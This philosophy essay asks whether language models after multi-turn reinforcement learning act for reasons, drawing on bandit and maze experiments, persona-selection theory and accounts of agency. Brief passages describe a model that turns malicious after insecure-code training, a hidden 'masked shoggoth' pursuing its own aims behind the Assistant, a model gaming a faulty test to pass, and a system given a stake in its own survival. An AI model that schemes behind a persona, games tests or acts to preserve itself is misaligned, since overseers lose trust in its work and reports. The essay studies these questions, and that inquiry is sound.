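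This objection to a strict sequence is fair, because the programmer can't tell whether the library function is the better repair without some idea of the steps involved. But simulation alone doesn't explain why a planner would stick to its choice. If two options are nearly equal and the estimates are noisy, a planner that simulates everything again at each turn may keep switching. Full simulation also takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible sequences multiplies with every turn. Settling some questions early can keep the rest manageable, which was a large part of Bratman's point.

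### Where a model's reasons might be

The most obvious candidate for the favourable attitude is the goal in the prompt, such as "fix the calendar". A sentence in a prompt is not an attitude, but a model could have a general tendency to favour whatever serves the goal it is given. Similarly, a removal worker may not care where a customer's sofa goes, but still has a reason to carry it upstairs because the customer asked. Davidson's broad notion of a favourable attitude covers this kind of tendency. Chai and Railton (2026) describe current systems similarly in *Agency in Humans and AI*, saying that people mostly specify the final goals and the systems form their own sub-goals and plans.

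Multi-turn training could produce this tendency if the tasks vary enough. When one task is to repair a file and another is to delete the same file, the model has to use the stated goal to earn the reward in both. If every episode has the same goal, such as winning one particular game, the model can earn the reward without using the sentence that states the goal. Its commands would still serve that goal, but they might stay the same if the prompt stated a different one.

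The belief could be in the text the model writes before a command, or in the network's internal states. Researchers look for internal beliefs with probes, which are small programs trained to read a fact, such as a position on a map, from the activity inside the network. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information. By Davidson's standard, the information also has to help cause the action, and two experiments show that it can be present without doing so.

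### Working out the right button and pressing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a text version of the bandit problem. The prompt describes coloured buttons, each with its own unknown average reward, and lists the results of earlier presses. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible.

The experimenters asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to follow a standard method called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In the version the model wrote out, each button gets the score

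UCB = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how often the model has pressed this button. The second term is large for buttons with few presses and infinite for a button with none, so the method tries everything before it settles. In one example, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and the others never. It correctly wrote that the others had infinite scores and should come first. Then it pressed green.

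The experimenters compared the model's calculations with its choices. They checked whether the button with the highest score in its calculation was the right one, and whether the model then pressed that button or only the best of the buttons it had already tried, which they call the greedy choice. Over 64 sets of buttons, the calculation was correct 87% of the time. Even when it was correct, the model made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the right one in only 21%. Elsewhere the paper gives 89% instead of 87% and 64% instead of 58%, but the gap between calculation and choice is large either way.

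Pressing green resembles weakness of will, in which a person judges one action best and intentionally does another. Davidson's theory allows for this, because a primary reason doesn't have to be the strongest one. Green had given high rewards, which was a reason to press it, but the transcript doesn't show whether the model pressed it for that reason or merely because green appeared most often in the prompt.

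Schmied and colleagues found this second tendency, which they call frequency bias, mainly in the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters. When they repeated one button many times in the history, this model chose that button 96% of the time, even though another had given higher rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, so its errors look more like a real preference for known rewards.

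They then trained the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. Each episode was 50 presses long, and the model's earlier presses determined what it saw later, so this was multi-turn training in which exploring could increase later reward. After training, both models lost less reward through bad choices. With ten buttons, the share of buttons the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the history repeated a button at most ten times, the share of choices that merely followed the repetition fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high when there were many more repetitions. An extra reward for pressing an untried button helped more, raising the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%.

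The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but its evidence is indirect. The experimenters measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and report no measurement of it in any model afterward. More exploration would be expected if the models had begun to act on their calculations, but also if they had simply picked up a habit of trying new buttons.

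Imitation worked even better. After training on 32,000 recorded episodes of the UCB method, the small model did about as well as the method itself, whether or not the recordings included the calculations. A model trained only on the presses behaved almost perfectly without writing down any reasons, so good choices alone don't show that a model made them for the reasons an expert would give.

### The belief-action gap

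Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a newer model, gpt-oss-20b. The model had to move through a maze on a 9-by-9 grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze and whether it held the key, wrote some reasoning and chose one of four directions. The main analysis covers 200 attempts, with 3,194 moves in total.

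The experimenters used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, whether it took itself to hold the key and whether it took the door to be open. They estimated its preferences from its moves, using a method that finds the values for each situation that would best explain the choices. The belief-action gap is then

R = max_a E[g(T(s, a))] − E[g(T(s, a_t))]

where g is the estimated value of a situation, T(s, a) is the situation that move a leads to from s, and a_t is the move the model made. The averages are over the situations the model might take itself to be in.

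Suppose the probes give an 80% probability that the key is to the right and a 20% probability that it is to the left. If moving towards the key is worth 1 and moving away is worth 0, moving right is worth 0.8 on average and moving left 0.2. If the model moves left, the gap between the better move and the one it made is 0.6. Moving right is still worth 0.2 less on average than what the model could get if it knew where the key was, and the experimenters count that loss separately.

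The experiment compared the moves the model made after reasoning with moves it was forced to make before reasoning. The last two rows of the table cover situations that the probes and the value model were not trained on.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from not knowing the exact situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
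| Probe finds the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Value model predicts the move | 29.2% | 45.2% |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the estimated beliefs and preferences better, even though the probes decoded its position less accurately. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves how the model uses information to choose its moves, and doesn't work just by giving it more accurate information about the maze.

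The size of the improvement is uncertain. The experimenters fitted separate values to the moves before and after reasoning, and the values for the earlier moves predicted those moves with accuracy barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Moves will look inconsistent with values that predict them badly, whatever the model is doing. The probes' accuracy may also have dropped only because the network no longer stores its position at the end of its reasoning, when it has already chosen a direction.

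Three examples show the gap without relying on these estimates. In each, the model walked into a wall, but when asked separately, it correctly reported a wall in that direction. The examples show that the model had this information available and didn't use it to choose its move. They don't prove that it believed the wall was there when it moved, because the question may have prompted it to look at something it had ignored.

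The experiment did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether multi-turn training closes the gap. It also doesn't bear on Bratman's theory, because the model saw none of its earlier moves or reasoning and had to work out its route again at every step.

### Written reasoning as a cause

Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning influences the move. They took the maze from one decision, added part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and made the model choose immediately. The model gave the move that had originally followed the added reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move originally made in that maze.

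In a second test, they inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This sentence always changed the model's preferred move when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and changed it 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in under 10% of cases. Editing the network's internal states was much less successful. Pushing them in a direction associated with another move worked 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push, although other edits might do better.

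Written reasoning can therefore cause a move. But Davidson requires that it cause the move in the right way, and the inserted sentence gives no reason for the move it recommends. A person who turns left because someone whispers "left" may be suggestible rather than convinced. A better test would be to change one premise, such as whether there is a wall on the left, and see whether the model avoids the wall while ignoring irrelevant changes. The borrowed reasoning comes closer to this because it contains premises, but they described a different situation from the model's own, and the model mostly followed them anyway.

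The experimenters forced the model to choose at many points in its reasoning to find when its preferred move stopped changing. This typically happened about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly announced a move, the preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, usually by about 500 tokens. By the model's own labels, 45% of sentences after the preference settled worked through the problem, compared with 25% before.

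Some of the later reasoning may therefore justify a choice the model has already made. It could also be checking that choice, as a person with a hunch might go through the details. The inserted sentences show that a late remark can still overturn a fairly confident choice. Studies in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI found that models can increasingly reason without writing the reasoning down.

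This makes the text a less complete record of a model's reasons, but it doesn't show that the model has none. Davidson didn't require people to spell out their reasons before acting, and a belief that never appears in the text could still cause a command.

In the button experiments, reinforcement learning relied heavily on written reasoning. The trained 2-billion-parameter model without reasoning barely matched the untrained one with it. Doubling the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens let the smaller model match the trained 9-billion-parameter model. Training can therefore make reasoning useful for choosing actions. It can also make reasoning useless for this, as in template collapse, where a model's stock phrases no longer depend on the situation and so can't give a reason to choose one command over another.

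### Looking ahead

Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learning systems which search forward through a model of their environment have a form of agency that we can reasonably call acting for reasons. Such a system works out what each option would lead to before it chooses. In the notation used for expected reward, it computes

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

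where the sum covers the situations s′ that option a might lead to. A system can also learn Q from past rewards alone, without representing those situations. The difference fits Davidson's theory well, because a prediction of what this option will lead to is close to a belief that the action is of the desired kind.

Tasks with two stages can help tell these systems apart. Suppose command A usually opens the first of two archives and command B usually opens the second. A model issues A, but this time it opens the second archive, where the model finds the file it needs. A system that repeats whatever was last rewarded will issue A again, while one that uses its knowledge of where the commands lead will issue B. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* reports that choices in such tasks often reflect this knowledge, and takes this as evidence of planning by simulation.

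There is little evidence that multi-turn training makes language models look ahead. Shrivastava and colleagues found that GRPO alone hardly improved a language model's predictions of terminal output, which suggests that the training does little to build the model of the environment that looking ahead requires. Pretraining may already have supplied a good one, and reinforcement learning could teach the language model to use it more, but better results alone would not show this.

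Noughts and crosses is a good example, because people usually play it by thinking ahead. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lost nearly every game against a strong search program before reinforcement learning, and drew on average afterwards. Against an opponent that moved at random, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. However, the game has only a few thousand positions, so a model can learn good replies without searching. The score also dropped to 0.45 when the prompt did not list the free squares, though a player that simulated the next few moves should have little trouble working them out.

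Current models may look ahead most clearly in the text they write. A model that writes "if I go up, I reach the door without the key" has represented an outcome before choosing. If changing that sentence changes the model's choice for the right reason, the reasoning is working as a short forward search. Multi-turn training would reward such sentences when they lead to better results, but a model trained on single responses can write them too.

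### From goals to desires

Davidson holds that a favourable attitude and a suitable belief are together enough for a reason. Butlin thinks a desire requires more than that. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he comes across. He doesn't want to hear anything and sees no value in what he does. The state and his beliefs together produce the behaviour, but he seems to have no reason to turn the radios on.

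According to the slides, Butlin adds two conditions for desire. A system has to use its goals in practical reasoning, meaning that its way of choosing actions can succeed or fail at serving them. It also has to acquire and revise its goals through processes that tend to make them cohere. For example, a person frustrated by two desires that repeatedly conflict may give one up, and a person who reflects on a desire may come to endorse or resist it.

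Multi-turn training could plausibly give a language model practical reasoning. A model's original function is to predict text, and Butlin leaves open whether it has also acquired the function of turning a stated goal into outputs that serve it. Rewarding a model for achieving thousands of different stated goals is a nearly direct way to give it that function. Single-response training can do the same for goals that one response can achieve.

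The other condition is harder to meet. Reinforcement learning applies a common measure of success to many tasks, which is one thing Butlin mentions. But the model normally receives its goal from the prompt and keeps it until the episode ends. If a user asks for a program that is very fast and very easy to read, training on failed attempts may improve the model's compromises between the two goals, but it doesn't weaken either goal. Butlin similarly criticizes the simulated characters in the virtual town, which reflect on their memories but keep the goals their designers set. Training that let a model revise its own long-term goals after repeated failure would come closer to meeting the condition, but ordinary multi-turn training doesn't do this.

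Someone who wants only a theory of action could reject these conditions, because the removal worker has a reason to carry the sofa without having formed the goal through reflection. Radioman is odd because nothing else about him makes sense of his behaviour. When a model repairs a calendar, there is at least a request that makes sense of what it does.

### Interpreting behaviour

Daniel Dennett, an interpretationist, argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen lets us predict its moves without knowing how the program works, whereas saying that a pocket calculator wants to get sums right adds nothing to what we could already predict.

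On this view, the kind of training that produced a system doesn't matter in itself. A copy trained on recordings can act for the same reasons as the original if it behaves the same way. Butlin's instrumental view, by contrast, ties agency to a history of learning.

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss systems that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals in plain language. They argue that these systems have beliefs and desires and make and update plans based on them, so we can predict what they will do using folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they want and believe. In later work, which the lecture slides summarise, they argue that interpretationism and most other leading theories of mind support this conclusion. They exclude any system whose moves are all explained by someone else's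 beliefs and desires about those moves. This rules out a marionette, because the puppeteer decides how it moves, but not a language model, because its designers had no beliefs about the particular commands it would issue.

Davidson also thought that we can find beliefs and desires in a creature only by interpreting it as largely rational, but he just partly supports the interpretationist case. He introduced swampman and denied that the replica would have any thoughts, because it had never encountered the things those thoughts would be about. A trained language model does have a history, so the example doesn't show that it lacks thoughts. But the example does show that Davidson, unlike Dennett, would have wanted to know what that history was.

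In the maze experiment, the method for estimating preferences is a mechanical kind of interpretation, since it looks for the values that make the observed moves most reasonable. It predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning. A simpler interpretation, that the model wants to reach the goal and knows the maze, does better. At 76.7% of the points where the experimenters forced a choice during the reasoning, the model preferred a move that a perfect planner could have chosen. Sometimes several moves are equally good, which makes such a match easier. Even so, the first method's poor result probably has more to do with the simple form of its values than with whether the model had an aim.

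The button experiment is less favourable. The model's written calculation favours an untried button, but the model usually presses the familiar one. An interpreter who trusts the calculation will therefore usually predict the wrong button. One who watches only the presses will usually predict the right one, but has to explain why the model doesn't act on its calculation. People are inconsistent too, so a single gap like this doesn't show that the model lacks beliefs and desires. But if such gaps were everywhere, no set of beliefs and desires would predict the model's behaviour well, and by the interpretationist's standard it wouldn't have any.

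### Coherence

Interpretationism therefore requires a good deal of coherence. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that rival realist theories should require it too. Realists about representation check whether a system has real internal states that stand for goals and outcomes, and whether it calculates with them. A system could meet both conditions and still undermine itself from one moment to the next.

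In Shea's example, a person at a buffet wants both food and the respect of their friends. To get enough of either, they have to weigh the two in a fairly stable way. Someone who gave up respect for food at one moment and food for respect at the next could be good at each calculation and still end up with neither. Shea adds that the danger grows as a system's ways of choosing become more complex, because more goals and methods can conflict. Realists therefore have to add a requirement of coherence, which interpretationists already have, and coherence, like skill at reaching goals, comes in degrees. Shea doesn't claim that this makes realism better than interpretationism.

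This helps explain why finding a goal or a belief inside a network would not settle whether a model acts for reasons. The probes in the maze experiment found information about the door and the key that the model didn't always use. The same point also counts against the interpretationist's claim that training makes no difference. Training doesn't matter to the definition, but something has to make the behaviour coherent, and Shea names training as one way engineers can do that.

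Multi-turn training can help a model keep to a plan within an episode. Suppose a model adds a check for century years in its third turn and removes it in its fifth to make the code shorter. The final tests fail, and training makes that sequence less likely. Training on single answers can discourage contradictions within an answer, but it gives the model no practice in keeping later commands consistent with earlier changes to a file.

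There is much less pressure of this kind between episodes. A model may favour speed over safety in one repair and safety over speed in the next without losing reward, as long as both repairs pass their tests. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language model systems are not normal agents that sustain coherent goals, because they inherit problems such as hallucination and unpredictability from the models inside them. Evidence that a model behaves coherently throughout one long repair would answer part of this objection. Answering the rest would also require evidence that the model makes similar trade-offs when the prompt, the task or the harness changes.

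## Which system acts, and whose goals it serves

Asking whether a model makes the same trade-offs in two repairs assumes that one system carried out both. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, doubt that language models are systems of the right kind. They start from what most definitions of agency share, that an agent does something by itself according to goals or norms, and derive three conditions:

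- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its interaction with its surroundings, which don't simply push it around.
- **Normativity.** The system has norms of its own, by which things can go well or badly for it.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism builds its membrane and the molecules inside. Because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, sugar is good for it and a chemical that damages the membrane is bad. By swimming, it also changes how much sugar it encounters.

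Barandiaran and Almendros think that people are networks of habits as well as organisms with a metabolism, and that these habits last because people keep acting on them. For example, someone who sees themselves as a philosopher may struggle to get a sentence right even though their survival doesn't depend on it. This seems to leave room for an agent without a metabolism, but Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the individuality and norms conditions for agency, and partly fail the asymmetry condition.

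Their conclusion depends on theories that tie the mind to a living, active body. They accept that language models could easily count as agents under a rival theory, in which the essence of mind is drawing inferences from representations of the world.

### Four candidates

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, it is hard even to say what the system is in ChatGPT's case. It could be the text the network is processing, the network itself, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. None of these maintains itself, since people maintain them from outside. The network's outputs also do not change the network.

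After multi-turn training, there are at least four candidates for the system that acts:

| Candidate | How long it lasts | Do its outputs change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until developers replace them | During training, but not once frozen |
| One episode | From the first prompt to the end | Yes, each turn adds to the context |
| The model with its harness | As long as someone keeps it running | Yes, through the context and any saved notes |
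| The character the model plays | As long as some model produces it | Only through the context, notes or further training |

The weights are a poor candidate for the agent because the same weights can run thousands of episodes at once. The task may be to add a feature to a program in one episode and to remove it in another. If the weights were the agent, they would be pursuing both goals. Perrier and Bennett similarly point out that several agents could run on one language model, which by itself keeps no record of earlier calls.

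An episode has more unity. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists the alternatives Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware that runs it, and a "virtual instance" of the model, which may be spread over several machines. In the calendar repair, the conversation corresponds to the episode. It contains the first edit, the failed test for 2000 and the correction, which are nearly everything we would mention to explain the fifth turn. An episode can also outlast a set of weights, because some developers update the weights during episodes.

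The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through a conversation in the way users imagine. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) sets out his argument. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process successive steps of a conversation, with only a transcript to connect them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, who is still a different person even with detailed notes from the last one.

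Keeling and Street reply that the doctors differ in memories and dispositions, whereas two copies of a model do not. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, memories included, it would be reasonable to say the same mind continued. They concede that this reply doesn't cover cases where the software sends some questions to a larger model and others to a smaller one. But a repair needs less continuity than a person does. The third and fifth turns may belong to the same activity as long as the third helped produce the fifth through the file and the context.

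Keeling and Street favour the character. They argue that the user and the model create it together, each predicting what the other thinks, much as two people bring characters to life in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. They consider the character real because assuming it has beliefs and desires lets us predict the conversation much better. This account fits a chat better than a software repair. A test program has no representation of the character, and there may be no user after the first prompt. If a character repairs the calendar, the model and its harness have to sustain that character on their own.

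The harness gives the system a longer memory. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some agency through notes and photographs. Perrier and Bennett are more sceptical about such aids. Shortening or rearranging the saved text may remove or change earlier decisions, and small changes in wording can alter what the model does. They think a person's identity rests on a body and a unified mind, and a corporation's on stable institutions such as the law.

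Chai and Railton think that AI systems could be agents in a similar way to corporations. A corporation can own property, outlive its members and be held responsible for what it does, all without a unified self. But it acts through people who are already agents, which weakens the comparison.

The system that edited dates.py seems best identified as the running episode, including the parts of the harness that carry out its commands and return the results. A developer who wants to know why every repair skips the same check should look at the weights. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. None of the candidates meets the strict condition, because none rebuilds itself as a bacterium does. An episode meets a weaker condition, because it is a definite process whose earlier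 steps shape its later ones.

### Imitating an author

The idea that a character acts comes from a view of what pretraining produces. Many people wrote the training text, so a model can predict it better by inferring what sort of author wrote each passage.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling their authors. Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author and 36% only an O author. A simple probe of the network's internal state partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set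 the starting state to the average for A articles, the network's output matched an A author 89% of the time.

Andreas concludes that the network as a whole isn't an agent, since its articles don't even express consistent beliefs. But it can imitate an agent if something in its context or internal state indicates which one. Large models show a similar effect on questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. In one experiment Andreas describes, a model given an ordinary prompt answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%.

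In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this view to later training. They argue that this training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that, on this view, the Assistant is made of fragments of many speakers and inherits its values from them.

The best evidence comes from surprising side effects of training. When experimenters trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Writing insecure code doesn't require such a wish, but a person who does it secretly is more likely to be malicious, so the training could have made the Assistant more like such a person. Training on the same outputs didn't have this effect when the prompts openly asked for insecure code. However, these experiments used fixed examples of what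 to write, so they don't show that reward over long episodes works the same way.

### Selecting a character or building a goal

On the strictest version of this view, reinforcement learning only selects which character the model imitates. With c for a character, the policy is a mixture:

π(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | x, c)

Training would then change P(c | x), the chance that each character appears, but not P(y | x, c), which describes what each character does.

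This could produce large gains. Suppose a model imitates a careful programmer in 20% of its repairs and a careless one in 80%. The careful programmer succeeds 90% of the time and the careless one 30%, so the model succeeds 42% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). If trainers keep only the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them, the careful programmer's share rises to about 43% (0.18/0.42). After two more rounds, the share is 87% and the model succeeds 82% of the time, although neither character has become better at repairs. Selection alone could never raise the model's success rate above 90%, because that is the careful programmer's own rate.

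Marks and colleagues don't go this far, because refining a character can also change its beliefs and goals. They also leave open whether there is agency outside the character. The underlying model might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them, a possibility called the "masked shoggoth" after a monster in horror fiction. Or the model might be like an operating system, running the Assistant without any aims of its own.

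A rival view is that reward over long episodes can make a model pursue goals that the training text never contained. A model trained to predict a chess grandmaster's moves does best if it copies the grandmaster's mistakes too, while a model rewarded for winning does better if it corrects them. When the result comes only after many moves, the model also has to learn which early moves help later. It might start by imitating the grandmaster and gradually keep only the parts of that imitation that help it win.

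AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, shows that reinforcement learning can produce goal pursuit without human examples. Chai and Railton note that it found entirely new moves and improved as its developers removed human input. Unlike AlphaZero, a language model starts with a great deal of human behaviour, and training may reuse that behaviour as long as it earns reward.

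After multi-turn training, Szot and colleagues' model solved some programming problems that it had never solved in over 2,000 attempts before training. Selecting among complete solutions that the untrained model already produced is unlikely to explain this result. Training could still have combined familiar steps in a new order, and learning a new skill doesn't mean that the model acquired a new goal.

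To look for a new goal, an experimenter could tell a trained model that one of the calendar tests is wrong and that the user cares only about correct dates. A model imitating a conscientious programmer should produce correct dates, while one that has acquired the goal of passing tests should satisfy the faulty test. Satisfying the faulty test would still be disputable evidence of a new goal, because the model could be imitating the people, described in plenty of text, who cut corners to pass a test. If every possible behaviour fits some character, the imitation view predicts nothing. Marks and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting that behaviour extremely unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against their view.

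Even if the imitation view is right, the model's edits are real. When a model imitates a programmer and changes dates.py, the file changes, just as an actor who plays a waiter and brings real soup to a table has served soup. The comparison can't prove that the model is an agent, because the actor already is one. It shows only that playing a part is compatible with doing something.

### Who starts and sustains an episode

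Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as reactive. A prompt starts it, and it is then carried towards an output along a partly random path. They are less definite about models with memory, planning and tools. These additions let a model change what guides it as it runs, which makes it more of a source of the interaction. They still deny that such a model is an agent, mainly because it lacks individuality and norms of its own.

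They also argue that models that process images lack the loop in which an agent's movements change what it senses, and so what it does next. A model trained on live websites has such a loop, because its clicks affect which page it sees next. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that the model explores the page for a purpose of its own.

Suppose a scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times, runs the calendar's tests every night and starts a model if a test fails. The scheduler starts the episode, and the harness keeps it going by calling the model after each observation. But the model's outputs determine which files to open, what to change and, unless the episode reaches a limit, when to finish.

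People also act in response to outside triggers. A doctor woken at night by a pager is still the one who treats the patient. But the doctor does other things between calls and could ignore the pager, while the model can do nothing until the harness runs it, and can then at most decline the task.

In an example from Barandiaran and Almendros, a nurse's care may be exactly what a hospital patient needs, but it is not the patient's action, because its source lies in the nurse. By this standard, the nightly repair starts with the scheduler, but much of what happens after that comes from the model.

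van Lier and Muñoz-Gil ask what is up to a system. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. They don't think it is up to a Mars rover whether it explores, or how. In the nightly repair, it seems to be up to the model how to fix the calendar, but hardly whether to work on the calendar at all.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that agency depends on an individual's own history, not on being alive. They deny that single-celled organisms are agents, because how these organisms react seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are. By their standard, the bacterium that Barandiaran and Almendros use as a clear case of agency is not an agent. Since researchers disagree about even the simplest cases, we can't assume that self-maintenance is what makes something an agent.

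Multi-turn training doesn't change what starts an episode, because the training software starts every one. Developers could give a model a tool for scheduling its next run, and its outputs would then cause some later episodes to begin. Training would teach the model to use this tool well only if the reward depended on what happened in the later run.

### How the boundary changes the verdict

The answer to who starts the nightly repair depends on where we draw the boundary of the system:

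| Boundary drawn around | What starts the episode | What calls the model at each turn | Where the record of earlier turns is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Something outside | Something outside | Outside |
| The network and harness | Something outside | Something inside | Inside |
| The network, harness and scheduler | Something inside | Something inside | Inside |

The machinery is the same in every row. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is a general feature of agency. They take Barandiaran's conditions, treat adaptation as a separate fourth condition, and claim that each can be judged only relative to a choice the observer makes. Together, these choices make up what they call a reference frame.

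To illustrate individuality, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person uses a stick, we can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a program that learns with a neural network might include or exclude its random number generator. For a language model, where we draw the boundary affects what selects a command. If the generator is outside, the network only supplies probabilities, and something else determines which command the harness runs.

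The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. Abel and colleagues cite a finding by Kenton and colleagues that the same situation can contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another.

Goals are even easier to attribute. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises mathematically. If the reward is always zero, all behaviour earns the maximum, so any behaviour is consistent with pursuing that reward. The observer therefore needs a further principle, such as preferring goals that help to predict what the system will do.

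Whether a frozen policy adapts is ambiguous in the same way, because its weights stay fixed while its commands change with new test results.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that we have to choose a frame, but they also call the choice arbitrary, which doesn't follow. A car's speed is relative to a frame too, but it is a matter of fact once we have chosen one. Some frames also explain more than others. For example, including the harness helps us predict what happens after a network fault, while treating a rock as having a goal doesn't help us predict anything new. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame and suggest predictive power as one standard.

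The boundary should at least stay the same throughout a comparison. If we include the harness for a model with multi-turn training and leave it out for one with single-response training, the first will seem to remember more and have more effect on the world. Part of that difference would come from the harness, which either model could use.

### Goals from outside

Barandiaran and Almendros give several reasons why language models lack norms of their own. People choose what the training rewards, and nothing bad happens to the model if it fails. The model also doesn't notice its mistakes by itself, even though it can often find them in an earlier output if someone asks. This last point is out of date for many models with multi-turn training, which recover from errors without being asked to check their work, but often because an error message alerts them.

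A norm for the calendar repair could come from the reward, the prompt or a need. The designers' reward shaped the weights during training and has no further role once the weights are frozen. The prompt gives the goal for the current episode. A repair can earn the full reward without meeting that goal. If the model handles February 2100 as a special case and leaves 2200 wrong, the tests may pass, but the user still has a faulty calendar. A need is something a system must obtain to keep existing, as the bacterium must obtain sugar. The model doesn't need a working calendar, since the same weights will run tomorrow whether or not the repair succeeds.

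One reply is that humans also get their goals from outside. Evolution gave us hunger and fear, and parents and teachers gave us many of our other aims. Chai and Railton describe people's social dispositions as the product of a long history of selection, and argue that the "upbringing" of AI systems needs as much attention as children's upbringing does. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adds that a theory of agency shouldn't exclude a system because of its origin. People are agents even though natural selection produced them, so having designers shouldn't rule out agency either.

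According to Chai and Railton, people and other animals can form and change their final goals, which helps them adapt to new circumstances, whereas humans mostly specify the final goals of current AI systems. But Chai and Railton don't think that agency as such requires the ability to form and change final goals. A system could receive its first goals from designers and later revise them.

The reply shows that a goal can come from outside and still become an agent's own, but not what makes the goal the agent's own. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that an organism has something at stake. Evolution may have given the bacterium its attraction to sugar, but it is the bacterium that dies without sugar. Likewise, a removal worker takes on a customer's goal, but does so for wages or a good reputation. The model has no such further interest in the calendar.

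Multi-turn training can produce tendencies that resemble the habits Barandiaran and Almendros accept as a basis for agency. Running the tests before finishing often leads to success, and success makes the model more likely to run them next time, so the tendency lasts because of its results. But the training software scores the attempts and changes the weights, and it could just as easily reward the opposite. Once the weights are frozen, even this resemblance disappears, because a failed repair has no effect on later ones unless the harness saves a record of it.

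Engineers could give a system something to lose. If it had to pay for its computing out of what it earned from repairs, and shut down when the money ran out, some results would threaten its continued existence. Barandiaran and Almendros could still object that it doesn't produce or maintain its own parts. In any case, the stake would come from how its owners run the system, so one copy of a trained model could have a stake while another copy had none.

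Acting also probably doesn't always require a stake. Someone who idly drums their fingers is doing something, even though nothing depends on it. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the person has other interests, and that these make the person an agent. That position is coherent, but those interests explain very little about the drumming. Having a stake seems more relevant to whether an outcome matters to a system than to whether the system brought it about.

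### Agency in degrees

Dung describes agency along five dimensions instead of using a single test. Some of these dimensions have a minimal and a more demanding level. The training effects in the table come from applying Dung's account to the evidence on multi-turn training.

| Dung's dimension | What it requires | Effect of multi-turn training |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite disturbances and, at a high level, choosing by representing outcomes and what leads to them | Raises the minimal level, with little evidence of an effect on the high one |
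| Autonomy | Starting to behave without a prompt and, at a high level, also relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Adds learning, but doesn't make the model start by itself |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else carrying out the action | None directly, since this depends on tools and permissions |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value and, at higher levels, coherent plans over long periods | Raises it, because later results affect which earlier steps the model learns |
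| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons | No clear effect |

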